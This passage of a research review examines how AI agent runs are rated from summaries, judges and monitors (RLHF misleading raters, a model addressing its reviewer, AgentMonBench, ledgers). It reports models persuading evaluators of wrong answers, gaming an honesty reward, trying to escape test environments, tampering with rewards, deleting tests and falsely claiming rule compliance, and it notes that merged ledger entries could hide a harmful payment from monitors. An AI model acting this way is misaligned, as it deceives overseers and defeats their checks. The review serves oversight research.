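Vivid descriptions of faults may sometimes help by making raters overreact. When summaries report few of an agent's deletions, each reported one needs a large penalty to discourage the behavior. The rater's overreaction supplies part of that penalty, though it would be the right size only by luck.

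### Models that learned to write for their raters

Several results suggest that training teaches models to exploit their readers, though none comes from an experiment with summaries of agent runs.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs. They found that training on an imperfect reward led the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Lang and colleagues cite this as evidence that deceptive inflation happens in practice.

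To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect one, given only when the answer was correct or the program passed every unit test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure".

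Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect reward taught the models to persuade, and that training on correctness has fewer side effects. The same result shows that approval can be a poor measure of progress, because a team that tracked nothing else might conclude that training on correctness had achieved little.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more recent example. During training, Claude Mythos Preview began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks did mention a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model that hadn't yet learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

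If a summarizer had read those code comments, they could have affected its summary. Anthropic doesn't report whether the comments raised the model's scores, so this is evidence that a model can learn to address its judge, but not that doing so earns a higher reward. The disclaimers are closer to overjustification. They may make a model look more honest, but they also make its answers less useful.

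Habits learned from a faulty reward may also spread to other tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The environments had various flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm rewards based on summaries would cause.

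### Training on a judge's diagnosis

A model-written account can guide training without setting the reward. In *What and When to Distill*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world, and on shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated store. Both environments signal at the end of a task whether the agent succeeded.

GRPO, a standard training method, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then gives every word of an attempt the same credit or blame. If the agent looks at ten products and buys the wrong one, the harmless page views get as much blame as the purchase.

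Li and colleagues use hindsight to distribute the credit better. Their method, SERL, gives feedback on what happened after each action to a copy of the model, which recalculates how probable that action was. An action that now seems more probable gets more credit if the run succeeded and less blame if it failed. This adjustment is limited in size and can't turn blame into credit. A smaller part of the method trains the agent to imitate the copy directly, so the final reward doesn't fully control what the agent learns.

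The feedback is normally the environment's raw response to an action, such as an error message. In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced it with a short diagnosis by an AI judge that had read the whole run. Some judges could also see a successful run for comparison.

| Feedback | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Raw response | 90.0% | 80.1% |
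| Raw response and a successful run | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6's diagnosis | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6's diagnosis, with a successful run | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's diagnosis | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's diagnosis, with a successful run | 76.7% | 68.8% |

A good diagnosis was nearly as useful as the raw response and much better than no feedback. But the judge made a large difference, and most of the benefit disappeared with Qwen's diagnoses.

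Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen did worse than Kimi because its context window was too small. It held 32,000 tokens, compared with Kimi's 256,000, and WebShop runs contain long pages that might have been truncated, causing omissions. But ALFWorld's observations are short, and Kimi's lead was about as large there (10 to 13 points) as on WebShop (9 to 13 points). Qwen's diagnoses also improved on GRPO by only about 1 point on ALFWorld, compared with about 5 on WebShop. So Kimi's lead may be due more to its being a better judge than to its larger window. Giving Kimi only the part of each run that fit in Qwen's window would help separate the two explanations.

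Poor diagnoses didn't make the agent worse than it was with GRPO, perhaps because success at the task still largely determined what the agent learned. This suggests that summaries are safer to use in training when a test determines whether a run succeeded and the summary helps identify which steps mattered. But many of the tasks where summaries are most needed have no such test.

### Failing runs that judges called complete

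If a task has tests, a developer can check how often judges disagree with the tests. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 5,723 training tasks for agents that work through a command line, each with automatic tests. They collected one run per task from the model DeepSeek-V3.2. They randomly sampled 300 runs that had failed their tests and asked four AI judges whether the agent had completed the task.

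The judges marked 63% to 70% of the runs as completed, and the majority verdict was "completed" for 67.7%. The judges agreed substantially (kappa = 0.74). They read the instructions and the complete trajectory, so omissions from a summary can't explain the result.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the failed runs are largely correct and go wrong only at a few critical steps. They use this to explain why training a model to imitate both successful and failed runs worked better than training it to imitate only successful ones, and why training it to avoid the failed runs worked worst.

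Failed runs can contain steps that are useful for training, but that doesn't show that the judges' verdicts were right. The refund agent's first 211 steps might be excellent examples of debugging. But a run with 399 good steps and one deleted test is still a bad run, and a judge that calls it complete has made a false acceptance. The training evidence is also thin, because the main benchmark has only 89 tasks. For the smaller of the two models tested this way, dropping the failed runs gave worse results than cutting the whole collection to the same size, but only by about two tasks.

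The judges may have been too lenient. When Cheng and colleagues examined the failures of the model they had trained, they found runs that could easily fool a reader. In one, the agent had to fix a document's layout using only approved synonyms. It removed every layout warning but used unapproved words, then claimed that it had followed the rules. In another, it had to decode text from the movements of a machine tool, but instead submitted a label it found in the file.

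The judges' agreement is weak evidence against leniency, because all four could have believed the same confident claim. Cheng and colleagues did not report how the judges rated runs that passed their tests, and they did not have people check the 300 verdicts.

The tests could also be wrong. A model wrote them, and automatic checks confirmed that they ran and that they failed before the agent started work, but the described checks didn't confirm that a correct solution would pass. A test that required a file format not mentioned in the instructions would pass these checks and reject good work. So the 67.7% probably reflects both lenient verdicts and faulty tests, and we can't determine the proportions from the study. People could estimate them by reading a sample of the disputed runs and checking the final files against the instructions.

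About 2,300 of the 5,723 runs passed their tests and about 3,400 failed. If a developer trained an agent using these judges instead of the tests, and the judges accepted every run that passed the tests, about half of the accepted runs would be runs that had failed.

### Tests, audits and models of the rater

Automatic tests don't rely on the summary, but they need checking too. During a month-long freeze in 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Because tests and judges tend to make different mistakes, a team could use both and read the full record of runs where the two disagree.

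Audits of full records make hidden failures riskier for the agent. Suppose summaries mention one deletion in ten, and auditors also read a random 10% of records and always notice a deletion. The share of deletions detected rises from 10% to 19%, and the penalty needed to discourage deletion falls from nine times the reward for a clean run to about 4.3 times. To detect half of the deletions, auditors would have to read about 44% of the records, which would be a lot of work for long runs.

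Penalizing whatever auditors find can also teach an agent to hide things from them. Anthropic says it modified a classifier that monitors training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier. Instead of penalizing the agent, a developer could use audits to find and fix the flaw, for example by telling the summarizer to report every change to the tests, and then retrain from an earlier version of the agent.

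Lang and colleagues also tried changing how the reward model learns. Their method infers which returns would explain the raters' choices, given what the raters saw and believed, rather than assuming that they saw everything. It found the best policy in three of four simulated settings, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the raters' choices didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

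This approach can't recover information that is missing from what raters see. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so raters' choices can reveal only the average value of the two cases, even with unlimited data. The method also requires knowing what raters believe when they see each observation. Small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the proof applies only when raters' choices contain enough information to infer the returns.

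For the refund agent, ratings of the few summaries that mention a deletion would show how much raters object to it. A reward model that reads the full record could then apply the same penalty to every deletion, including those that raters never saw. It couldn't learn a penalty this way for a behavior that no summary mentions.

Vividness should be easier to handle, because the developer can control the wording. The developer could estimate β by showing raters flat and vivid summaries of the same runs, then correct for it in the reward model. A simpler option is to choose the style of each summary at random. This would turn much of the bias into noise, which more comparisons can average out. Some behaviors would probably still sound more alarming than others in any style, so some bias might remain.

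## Summaries that helped the judge

A rater can also misjudge a run after reading the full record, because the line that matters may be one among thousands. A summary helps when it brings the rater's verdict closer to a careful reader's than the full record would. Three groups of researchers tested this in 2026, and each found cases where AI models judged better from a condensed or rearranged account than from the original material.

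### Grammar notes for a weaker model

In a July 2026 experiment, researchers considered a future in which AI agents produce thousands of pieces of safety research and people have to decide from a summary whether the next model is safe to release. They used translation as a small-scale substitute. They invented 48 languages, taking each grammar rule from a catalog of features found in real languages. Each language had a few common rules, such as a word order and a plural ending, and some rarer exceptions.

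A strong model saw 100 short phrases with their English translations and wrote a summary of the grammar within a length limit. A weaker model then used the summary on 40 new phrases. All the models had a glossary, so the summary only had to explain the grammar.

In the task closest to rating, the weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, checked translations. For each phrase, the researchers prepared a correct translation and an incorrect one that used the right words but broke one rule. With summaries by Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma-3-12B judged up to 77% of the translations correctly. It did worse with all 100 examples or with the complete rulebook the researchers had used to build the language.

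The weakest reader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged correctly 64% of the time with a summary and 51% with only the glossary, which is about the same as guessing. The same summary did not improve Qwen's own translations. A rater may therefore be able to use a summary to check work it couldn't do itself, as people will need to do if agents become more capable than humans.

When Gemma had to write the translations, it got 43% right with Opus's 150-token summary, 40% with the 100 examples (a difference within the margin of error), and 50% with both. Gemma again did better with Opus's summary than with the rulebook, perhaps because the summary left out confusing exceptions or because it explained the rules better. To find out which, the researchers cut the rulebook down to the rules that Opus had included. Gemma still did better with the summary, so the wording made the difference. The summary helped because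 it was clear rather than vivid, but the result shows that two accounts of the same facts can lead a reader to different answers.

Skill at the task didn't guarantee a good summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly from the examples, and Opus translated 99%. But Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 worked examples, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. Sonnet made seven times as many errors as Opus, so the two models are further apart than their scores suggest. A model may also be able to translate by imitating similar examples without working out the rule behind them.

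In one language, for example, a prefix marks objects that are animals. Sonnet wrote instead that the prefix marks singular objects and that objects without it are plural. A reader who followed this explanation would turn "rocks hold cup" into "rocks hold cups". A team choosing a model to summarize agent runs should therefore test how well raters judge from its summaries, not how well it does the agents' work.

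### When the examples disagree

Agent records contain errors and contradictions. To imitate these, the researchers rewrote some of the example sentences in the wrong word order. Opus often stopped committing to a word order when the examples conflicted, but Sonnet kept stating one even when half of the examples were wrong.

Opus's caution is better than a confident error, but it also lost information. In the language with the animal prefix, 50 of the 100 examples kept the true word order and the other 50 were spread over five wrong orders, about ten each, so the true order was still roughly five times as common as any other. Opus wrote that the words could come in any order and told the reader to identify the object by its prefix. That doesn't work for "rocks hold cup", because a cup isn't an animal and has no prefix. Sonnet gave the same wrong order it had given when the examples were clean,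 and added that the order was flexible.

A summary that reported how often each order appeared would have been more useful than either. Similarly, if a test in an agent run passed twice and failed once, writing "passed in two of three attempts" is better than writing "passed" or leaving the test out.

Grammar rules are easier for a summarizer to catch because they show up in many examples, whereas an agent may delete a test only once. The checking task also gave little weight to rare rules, because the incorrect translations broke each rule about as often as it came up in the examples. Like Anthropic's 98% completeness figure, the 77% is an average, so it is weak evidence of how well summaries capture rare but serious facts.

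The summarizers were also trying to help, and the researchers say the approach doesn't work if the summarizer is scheming against the people who rely on it.

### Finding decisions that a user should check

Sun and colleagues tested models on records of software work, where the important fact may appear only once. In their benchmark, AgentMonBench, a monitor must find consequential decisions that the user may not know about and point to the evidence. The benchmark has three tests of 100 cases each.

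SpecGAP starts with a software project and a document describing what the software should do. Sun and colleagues deleted four or five requirements from most of the documents and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the document no longer specifies, such as how a scoring program treats unanswered questions.

SilentSwap keeps the document complete and alters the code. Each project contains five changes that contradict the document but still pass the project's existing tests. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might accept any answer with a similar meaning.

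FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection that Transluce also studied. In each session, the user eventually objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor receives the record up to that point and has to identify the decision, explain why it matters and cite one or two passages as evidence.

A monitor can read the original material or use the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, the linked record that a program builds from fixed rules without a language model. The program splits the material into small pieces, such as a statement in the code or a tool call with its result. It then groups the pieces by activity, such as a request with its actions and responses in a session, or a condition, an operation and a result in code.

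Next, the program places these groups under the task or function they belong to and adds links between them, for example where one function calls another or a task refers back to an earlier one. For code, the monitor chooses which files to open and gets the relevant functions along with the code directly linked to them. For sessions, the graph keeps nearly everything and mainly rearranges it, so any benefit there has little to do with having less to read.

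This grouping may help less with runs like the refund agent's. The agent took all 400 steps in response to one request, so the program might put almost all of them in a single group. Sessions where the user makes many separate requests should benefit more.

### Better at locating evidence than at interpreting it

The table averages the scores of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested. All scores run from 0 to 1. A program calculated the Localization F1, the Localization Score and the Evidence Hit Rate, and two AI judges gave the rest.

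| Test | What the score measures | Original material | With graph | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Localization F1: how well the cited code matches the code behind the missing requirements | 0.39 | 0.48 | 8 of 8 |
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1: how many missing requirements the monitor identified, with a penalty for wrong findings | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7 of 8 |
| SpecGAP | Question Quality: whether its question to the user would settle a requirement that it found | 0.75 | 0.83 | 7 of 8 |
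| SilentSwap | Localization Score: overlap between the cited lines and the altered lines | 0.41 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |
| SilentSwap | Localization Correctness: whether it located all five alterations (half credit for three or four) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 8 of 8 |
| SilentSwap | Change Correctness: whether it fully explained all five (half credit for four) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence Hit Rate: whether it cited at least one of the reference passages | 0.51 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |
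| FeedbackTrace | Evidence Support Score: whether the cited passages prove the point at issue | 0.49 | 0.54 | 7 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification Point Alignment: whether it identified the right decision, its effect and what the user should confirm | 0.42 | 0.47 | 7 of 8 |

The largest gain was in finding the altered lines in SilentSwap. The models improved much less at explaining what the alterations did. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because a monitor gets partial credit for each location it finds but no credit for its explanations unless at least four of the five are right.

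In the real sessions, the gains were smaller and varied between models. On Verification Point Alignment, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.10, while GPT-5.6 Terra lost 0.005. The best model with the graph scored only 0.52. The average gain of 0.05 on 100 sessions could be partly luck, and Sun and colleagues give no confidence intervals. All eight models cited a reference passage more often with the graph, but they read the same sessions, so their results aren't independent.

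The graph helped most clearly in long sessions. Sun and colleagues broke down results by session length for three models. Without the graph, the models' average hit rate fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. In the longest third, the graph raised the average by 0.11, and all three models improved. In the shorter sessions, it sometimes made a model worse.

These scores don't count false alarms, because the monitors were told that every session contained a decision worth reporting. In a separate test, half of the sessions contained no such decision. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that deserved a flag, up from 46%, and 16% of those that didn't, down from 36%. If 50 of 1,000 sessions deserved a flag, the graph would raise correct flags from 23 to 27 and cut false alarms from 342 to 152, so reviewers would have about half as many flagged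 sessions to check. GPT-5.6 Luna improved less and, even with the graph, flagged 84% of the sessions that didn't deserve it.

Sun and colleagues also gave the coding agent Codex their graph, along with instructions about when to review the work and what to look for. They tested it on five research tasks, each with a hidden problem. In one, an agent had checked its connection to an online service using only a stored response. Codex told the user about the problem in all five tasks with the graph and instructions, and in none without them. The instructions alone could explain the difference.

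### A ledger for rules that nobody has written yet

AgentMonBench tells the monitor what kind of problem to look for. But a company that stores agent runs may not yet know what it will need to check. After an incident, for example, it might forbid agents from emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned, and then want to know which old runs broke that rule.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could check such rules against a ledger, a short factual record of each run. A writer model reads the run once and writes the ledger. It doesn't see any rules and is told to leave out judgments. Later, a reader model gets one rule and the ledger, but not the run. In the main experiments, both models were a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

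The best ledgers were narratives of roughly 1,100 to 1,900 tokens that described every action in order, with its outcome and its recipient, amount or file. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a structured ledger with seven fixed sections, including one for actions that changed something and one for limits the user had set.

They used 900 runs from three existing collections. SHADE-Arena has long office-style tasks, and in half of the SHADE-Arena runs they used, the agent had also completed a hidden harmful task. The runs from τ-bench and τ²-bench are shorter and involve customer service. In the first set of rules, each rule forbade a single action and named the tool that performs it. The second set expressed the same rules in plain words. The third set required the reader to combine facts, for example by adding up payments. Scripts worked out the correct answers from the tool logs.

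The reader gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run that broke the rule gets a higher score than one that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. A larger version of Gemma with 31 billion parameters also read the full runs.

| Runs | Rules | 12B model, full run | 12B model, narrative ledger | 31B model, full run |
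|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Tool named | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena | Plain words | 0.836 | 0.891 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena | Combined facts | 0.706 | 0.777 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench | Tool named | 0.830 | 0.938 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench | Plain words | 0.769 | 0.920 | 0.829 |
| τ-bench | Combined facts | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.905 |
| τ²-bench | Tool named | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| τ²-bench | Plain words | 0.816 | 0.966 | 0.969 |

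The 12B model scored at least as high with the ledger as with the full run in all eight rows. Nagarajan and colleagues count four of these differences as statistically significant: combined facts on SHADE-Arena, both kinds of single-action rule on τ-bench, and plain words on τ²-bench. In five of the eight rows, the 31B model with the full run scored higher than the 12B model with the ledger. A ledger can therefore make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage, but often not all of it.

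Most of the gain on combined facts came from the rule about unmentioned email recipients. With the full runs, the 12B model declared a violation in 198 of the 207 runs that had followed this rule. It also caught nearly all the real violations, but only because it flagged almost every run. With the ledger, it missed 20 of the 93 violations but ranked the runs much better overall, with an AUC of 0.840 instead of 0.591.

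Much of the benefit may come from having the relevant actions already listed. When Nagarajan and colleagues made the 12B model list those actions before judging a full run, they no longer found a significant difference between the full run and the ledger. The graph in AgentMonBench might also have helped less if the monitors had reasoned more, since six of the eight ran with reasoning switched off and the other two with little of it.

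### What the ledger saves

Writing a ledger takes about as many tokens as reading the run once. On SHADE-Arena, checking a single rule takes 34,000 tokens per run with a ledger and 30,100 without one. The ledger saves tokens from the second rule onward, and checking eight rules separately takes 48,800 tokens with it instead of 240,400.

The saving depends on the rules arriving at different times. If a company already has all its rules, a model can read the run once and check them together. In a separate set of calendar tasks, checking ten rules in one call took about 51,000 tokens with full runs and 48,000 with structured ledgers, with nearly the same accuracy.

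For some rules, a company may not need a model to write the record. A script that listed each tool call with details such as addresses and amounts scored 0.963 on the τ-bench rules that named a tool, slightly above the narrative ledger, and it was much cheaper. The comparison somewhat favors the script because, in half of the runs, it could read tool calls that were missing from the version the models saw. But the script's list scored 0.496 on combined facts, no better than guessing. It left out the user's messages and the information the reader needed to count orders or add up payments.

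### What the ledger loses

An ordinary summary did much worse than a ledger. Nagarajan and colleagues asked the same writer for a concise factual summary of what the user wanted and what the agent did. On 100 SHADE-Arena runs, counting only the rules that named a tool, readers scored 0.743 with this summary, 0.882 with the narrative ledger, and 0.881 with the full run. The summary had a lower length limit, which explains some of the gap. Narrative ledgers limited to 1,600 tokens scored 0.818, and most of them broke off before the end.

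Details often disappear when a writer merges repeated actions. One structured ledger merged ten purchases into one line and left out an amount that a spending rule depended on. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledger kept that detail with the action in 71% of cases, and the structured ledger in 30%. For the refund agent, a summary that said "changed 14 test files" would hide the deletion from anyone who later asked whether the agent had removed a test.

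Ledgers also did badly when the evidence was inside a long file or command output. On 159 runs in which agents operated a computer, the 12B model detected sabotage with an AUC of 0.770 from the narrative ledger and 0.896 from the full run. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 20 attacks that the reader had caught in the full run but missed with a structured ledger. The evidence was missing from the ledger in eight of them. A more complete ledger would not have fixed another six, because the reader overlooked evidence that was already there, including a changed salary that was stated outright.

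Rules about the content of messages were even harder. For two such rules, including one against sending someone's private information to other people, the judge scored 0.559 with the ledger and 0.685 with the full run. The ledger might record that the agent sent an email and to whom, but not what the email said.

In the telecom runs of τ²-bench, customers could change settings on their own phones, and the ledgers often recorded a change but not who had made it. This omission caused a different error. One rule forbade the agent from turning on roaming. In 14 of the runs that followed this rule, the customer had switched roaming on or off, but the ledger didn't make that clear. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these 14 runs, and none of the other 247 that followed the rule.

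Anything the writer leaves out is missing from every later check, so one omission can produce the same mistake under many rules. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original runs. They didn't test agents that try to influence the ledger. An agent that expected the ledger to combine repeated actions into one line could hide a harmful payment among many ordinary ones.

### What the useful formats have in common

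In the formats that helped, facts that a reader has to interpret together appear together. Opus's grammar notes stated a rule with the condition for using it. The graph puts a request next to the action and the response, and the narrative ledger puts a payment next to its amount and recipient. When Sun and colleagues removed either the grouping by activity or the organization by task, the Evidence Support Score fell for all three models they tested. In five of those six cases, the score was lower than the same model's score with the original session.

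Showing models how code is connected isn't enough to help them find the relevant parts. Sun and colleagues also tried RepoGraph, an existing tool that shows each function alongside the code connected to it but doesn't link the code to the user's requirements. In 13 of 16 comparisons, models located the relevant code less accurately with RepoGraph than with plain files.

Brevity isn't enough either, as the concise summaries of SHADE-Arena runs show. But adding the whole record to a good summary can worsen the reader's performance. When the 12B reader got the full action log after the narrative ledger, its AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.691 for combined facts on SHADE-Arena and from 0.920 to 0.789 for plain-worded rules on τ-bench. Putting the log before the ledger recovered about half of each loss, so position mattered as well as length. Gemma's translations, by contrast, improved when it had both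 the grammar summary and the examples, perhaps because 100 short phrases are much easier to use than a log of 29,000 tokens.

This suggests giving the rater a complete list of actions with links to the source, and having the rater open the source only when a verdict depends on it. For example, the rater could follow the link from a listed email to check what it said. The rater has to know when to look, though, and letting AI judges select their own evidence from desktop runs helped some models and hurt others.

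No human raters used the grammar notes, the graph or the ledgers to judge anything. People helped check AgentMonBench's reference answers, but models did all the monitoring. The results may not carry over to human raters, because people tire, skip text and bring their own expectations, and because the web-agent interface built on the Specification display may have made people more confident in their mistakes.

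People might also gain more from a ledger than models do. At 250 words a minute, a typical SHADE-Arena run would take about 83 minutes to read and its narrative ledger about six. Few reviewers would read the full run, so the realistic alternative to a ledger is skimming the run for six minutes. A trial could give one group of reviewers the ledger and another the searchable record, allow both groups six minutes per run, and compare their false acceptances, false alarms and confidence. It should include some runs whose only evidence is inside a file or a message, where the ledgers did worst.
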